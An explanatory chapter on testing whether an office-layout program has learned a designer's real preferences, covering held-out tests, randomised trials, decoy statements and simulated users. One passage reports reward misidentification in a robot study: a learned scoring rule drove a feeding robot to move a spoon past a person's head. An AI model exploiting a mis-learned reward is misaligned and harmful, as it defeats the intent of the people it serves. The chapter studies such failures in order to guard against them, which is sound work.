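The easiest check is to hold back some past edits, train the program on the rest, and measure how well it predicts the ones held back. The held-back edits should come from later projects in other rooms, because two edits made in the same room on the same afternoon are almost identical.

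A program can pass this test for the wrong reason. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained scoring rules on about 52,000 comparisons for each of three simulated robot tasks. They generated the comparisons with a formula, so they knew the true preferences. They tested each learned rule on held-back comparisons and then trained a robot to maximise the rule's score.

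| Task | Accuracy on held-back comparisons | Success with the learned rule | Success with the true formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front, so "further back" and "closer to the mouth" meant the same thing in the training data. The learned rule rewarded moving back, and the robot took the spoon past the person's head. An optimiser for office layouts can make the same kind of mistake. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) makes the general point that accuracy on old outputs may mislead once the system produces different ones.

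Accuracy can also fail to reveal damaged training data. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, swapped the preferred and rejected responses in some training pairs, then trained models to score AI-written responses. Swapping 10% of the pairs lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. But swapping about 16% halved the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses for the smaller of two models, and swapping 33% did so for the larger. As more pairs were swapped, picking the top-scoring response from a set of up to 64 helped less, although the models' scores for their picks kept rising.

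A program that predicts 75% of a designer's choices may have learned nothing about that designer, so the firm should also compare it with a program that uses only the client's stated weights and one trained on other designers' edits. In *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the best model correctly identified which of two answers suited a particular person 72 to 76% of the time, depending on the topic, without any information about that person. Some personal wishes overlap with what most people want, and the unsuitable answers were also slightly less helpful in general.

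### Predicting edits on a new problem

A harder test uses a room where the competing explanations give different predictions. In the first office, turning three desks towards the door also moved them away from the printer. A program with a weight of 0.6 on door-facing and one with a weight of 0.6 on distance from the printer would both score that edit at −0.8 + 1.8 = 1, so they would predict it equally well.

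Suppose the printer in the next office stands beside the door. Turning three desks towards the door raises the door score by 3, lowers the printer score by 3 and lowers compactness by 1. The first program scores the edit at −0.8 + 1.8 = 1 and the second at −0.8 − 1.8 = −2.6. Under the noisy-choice model with *β* = 1, the probability that the designer prefers the edited layout is 0.73 under the first program and 0.07 under the second. The edit is therefore about ten times as probable under the door explanation as under the printer explanation.

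A failed prediction in a new room is harder to interpret, because the room may differ in some way the program doesn't measure, or the designer may know something about it that the program doesn't. *Edit Recommendation* (Kikuta, November 2026) gives an idea of how often this happens with text. It introduces EditRecBench, a benchmark built from real conversations in which people asked ChatGPT to change code, documents and other drafts. A language model reads the conversation up to the latest draft and makes five guesses at the user's next request. Another model judges whether any guess matches the changes the user actually asked for.

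The best of eight models, GPT-6.1 Sol, matched 47% of 1,136 requests. A fixed list of five popular requests, such as making the text shorter, matched 17%. The best model matched 57% of the requests that contained no new information, but only 18% of those that did. In one example, the assistant had polished an email asking for a training session, and the user wanted to add that the session could take place at the team's regular Monday meeting, which hadn't come up earlier in the conversation.

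Kikuta concluded that some requests are inherently difficult to predict, and trained a second model to decide when the guesses are worth showing. At one setting, it showed guesses for 28% of drafts, and 62% of those sets of guesses contained a match, but users would have missed most of the correct guesses. The study didn't test the guesses on users. It used typed requests rather than manual edits, and only one request per person. It therefore measures how well a model predicts a request from the current conversation, not how well it learns someone's taste over many projects.

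A test of the office program should count separately the edits that depended on facts missing from the program's data, such as the builders' plans to brick up a door.

### Comparing edit cost with and without the criterion

If the criterion is right, designers should have less to change. But they may also change less because they are tired, have come to trust the program, or have adjusted their habits to what it produces.

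*DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows how these causes can be hard to separate. Its system organises seminars by email and turns a user's edits into templates and written policies for later messages. Ten people used it on two consecutive days with simulated speakers. Their average rating of the effort fell from 3.20 to 1.88 out of 7 (*p* = 0.054), and their reliance on the system rose from 4.90 to 5.75. One participant reported making fewer edits because the system had picked up their style. Another had begun to skim parts of the interface, trusting the system to flag problems. Better drafts and lighter checking would both reduce editing, and without a control group the study can't separate their effects. Practice with the task could also have reduced the effort.

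The headset study of virtual windows compared several methods, but its participants received different instructions for the manual one. A useful trial has to change only the criterion.

### A trial for the office program

Suppose a firm wants to know whether to add door-facing to the program its designers use. It could run the trial like this:

1. For the first month, all designers use the program without the new criterion, and the firm records how many desks they change in each layout.
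2. The firm then randomly assigns half the designers to a version with the criterion. The rest form the control group.
3. In the group with the criterion, the program leaves it out of one proposal in five, chosen at random. Designers know that this happens but not which proposals it affects.
4. Both versions keep learning the weights on compactness and daylight, each from its own group's edits only.

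The third step draws on the micro-randomised trial, which assigns a treatment to each person many times instead of once. In *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026), the system gave students one of four review activities after each practice session, with equal probability and regardless of what had happened earlier. The fourth step keeps the control version from learning about doors from the other group's edits. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) recommends this separation, but notes that it can require too many resources for large systems.

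The results might look like this.

| Average desks changed per layout | First month | Third month |
|---|---|---|
| Control group | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| Other group, proposals with the criterion | – | 3.5 |
| Other group, proposals without it | 6.0 | 4.5 |

Between the first and third months, changes per layout fell by 2.5 in the group using the criterion and by 1.5 in the control group, so the criterion accounts for a reduction of only 1 change per layout.

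The last row shows that designers who usually receive desks facing the door still correct proposals without them as much as the control group does, so they are still checking. If that figure were 3.5, they would be making fewer changes whatever the program proposed, which would suggest deference. If it were 5.5, the proposals might have taught them to expect desks facing the door, in which case the program would have helped create the preference it was supposed to discover.

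The firm can test for deference more directly by planting faults in some proposals. In *Think Before You Accept* (2026), students decided which of eight AI writing suggestions to adopt, four of them sound and four deliberately flawed. An office proposal could occasionally include a desk that stops a cupboard from opening, and the firm would fix it before the client saw the plan. If designers catch fewer of these faults over time, a falling edit count is weaker evidence that the criterion is right.

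The trial also has to be long enough and large enough. People need time to adjust, so researchers often discard the first part of an experiment. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that moving the cut-off changes how much weight the result gives to later stages of adaptation, so the firm should report each month separately. As for size, suppose the number of changes has a standard deviation of 3. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1 at the usual 5% significance level, the firm would need about

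2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 3² / 1² ≈ 141

layouts per group. Layouts by the same designer tend to be alike, which raises the number. With ten layouts per designer and a correlation of 0.1 between them, each group would need about 270 layouts, or 27 designers. A small firm can't run such a trial, but it can still vary the proposals at random for each designer and treat the result as a rough guide.

### Showing the criterion to the designer

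The program can also display what it has learned, for example that the designer likes about half the desks to face the door, and let the designer correct or reject it. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) tested this with about 900 people, half of whom judged moral dilemmas and half of whom chose films. Each person made 20 choices. In two versions of the experiment, the program followed each choice with three statements about what it had inferred, such as a liking for emotional depth. One version let people keep or remove each statement, and the other let them choose from five levels, from wanting to skip something to loving it.

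| Change in accuracy on held-back choices | Keep or remove | Five levels |
|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | +4.5 points | +2.3 points |
| Films | −0.7 points (not significant) | +2.6 points |

The corrections helped most when the program had seen only a few choices, so it makes sense to ask a designer for them early. But people's approval of a profile was poor evidence of its accuracy. People who chose films preferred the profile based on their keep-or-remove corrections, although it predicted their choices no better than one made without them.

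People may even accept a description of a choice they never made. In another of Wu's experiments, 50 people picked the better of two AI responses and then explained their choice. In four trials per person, the explanation page presented the rejected response as the chosen one. People failed to notice 91% of these swaps, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected response. A designer who agrees with "you like desks to face the door" might agree just as readily with "you like desks away from the printer".

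A better test includes a decoy, a statement of a preference that the program did not infer. The program could show the designer both statements without indicating which one it had inferred, and then show pairs of layouts that differ in only one of the two features described. If the designer accepts both statements but consistently picks layouts with desks facing the door, those choices are better evidence of the designer's preference than the acceptance of both statements.

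A rejection isn't always accurate either, since people don't notice all their own habits. A designer may also reasonably reject a description they know is accurate because they don't want the program to use it in certain ways. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) asked people separately whether an inference about them was accurate and whether they were comfortable with particular uses of it. The office program should ask both questions, because a designer may agree that they like desks that face the door but not want the program to impose this on colleagues' layouts.

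### Outcomes nobody edited for

Desks facing the door may also affect things the designer wasn't trying to change. Staff might make fewer requests to move but complain about people walking past their screens, and clients might send fewer plans back. The firm should choose which effects to measure before the trial, since someone who checks twenty measures afterwards will probably find one that improved by chance. It should also survey the people who sit at the desks, as San Francisco's school district surveyed parents after changing its start times.

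Outcome measures can miss what people care about. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people played customers dealing with an AI service agent. An automatic check compared the final state of the company's database with the expected one. People judged 71% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. An outcome can also improve without confirming that the learned preference is right, as when Alibaba's larger boxes saved packing time.

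### Simulated users

A simulated user is a program that edits or answers according to preferences the researchers have given it. Researchers can therefore compare the learned weight directly with the true one, which they can't do in tests on people. For the office, they could simulate designers with *w* = 0.6 and check whether the estimate approaches 0.6. They should also simulate designers with *w* = 0 who dislike being near the printer, to find out how often the learning method wrongly infers a preference about doors.

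*Let's Have a Conversation*, by Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin, applies this approach to scheduling. The problem was to give each of ten San Francisco schools one of three start times, which allows 59,049 timetables. The researchers used language models to play 436 parents, principals and other stakeholders. Each had a hidden utility function, which is a formula for how much they value a timetable:

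utility = *w*₁ × start time at their own school + *w*₂ × student load + *w*₃ × disruption.

The start time scores 0, 0.5 or 1. Load and disruption each score 1 if the timetable stays within the stakeholder's limit and 0 otherwise. With weights of 0.5 for start time, 0.3 for load and 0.2 for disruption, a timetable that gives the school its second-best time, meets the load limit and exceeds the disruption limit scores (0.5 × 0.5) + 0.3 + 0 = 0.55.

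The stakeholders discussed timetables with eight versions of an AI optimisation agent in a total of 3,488 conversations. The main comparison uses one version, which could change the model only through a fixed set of tools. Conversations with this version reached a timetable with the highest possible utility 65% of the time, compared with 17% when the stakeholder sent one message and received one reply. Telling stakeholders to put everything relevant in that one message raised the 17% to only 26%.

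The gap supports the idea that people need to see proposals before they can explain what they want, but part of the gap comes from the experiment's design. Each conversation allowed several attempts, and the researchers counted the best timetable from any of them. The stakeholders could also use a tool that showed whether a timetable had reached their maximum utility, and real parents have no such tool. Stakeholders who spoke vaguely and received only a yes or no from this tool succeeded 44% of the time.

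The stakeholders in this study gave feedback through conversation instead of manual edits. A simulated parent might object that early drop-off is hard for the family, but never moves a school on the timetable. The optimisation agent already had a way to handle everything the stakeholders cared about, so the study doesn't test whether the agent could discover a missing criterion.

Simulated users also behave better than people do. Zhou and colleagues had 31 language models play the customer in the same tasks as their 451 participants. Of GPT-4o's messages, 49% were polite and 1% were short, compared with 15% and 29% of people's messages. The service agent completed 64% of tasks with people and up to 78% with simulated customers. Instructing one model to behave more like the participants brought some features of its behaviour closer to theirs but made the overall match worse.

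*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model simulated the user. The simulated users were least reliable as stand-ins for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

Simulated edits also cannot test the program's main assumption if the researchers generate them with the same noisy-choice model the program learns with, because the assumption is then true by construction. The simulation should therefore include designers who tire, copy their last layout or change their minds. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulation for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the conclusions hold.

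### Keeping, revising or removing the criterion

The firm should decide what each result would mean before it sees any of them.

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| The criterion improves predictions in new rooms, saves changes compared with the control group, and the designer accepts it | Keep it |
| It predicts well except in rooms whose door opens onto a noisy area | Revise it to exclude those doors |
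| Designers often turn some of the desks back | Revise it by lowering the weight, or by giving no credit beyond five desks |
| The designer accepts it but doesn't want it in colleagues' layouts | Revise it to apply only to that designer |
| Distance from the printer predicts edits in new rooms better | Remove it and test the printer instead |
| Designers change proposals without it no more than proposals with it, and still catch planted faults | Remove it |
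| Designers make fewer changes but miss more planted faults | Don't count the saving, and repeat the trial with better checking |

Some results will conflict. If the criterion predicts edits well but the designer rejects it, the program should stop using it in proposals, because it may only reflect a habit the designer would like to drop. If the designer likes the criterion but staff complain about their screens, the client has to decide whose view to follow.

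Many results will also be unclear. In a trial of the size calculated above, a measured saving of 1 change per layout would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3 to 1.7. If the interval included zero, the firm could use door-facing only to choose between layouts with nearly equal stated scores while it collects more edits.
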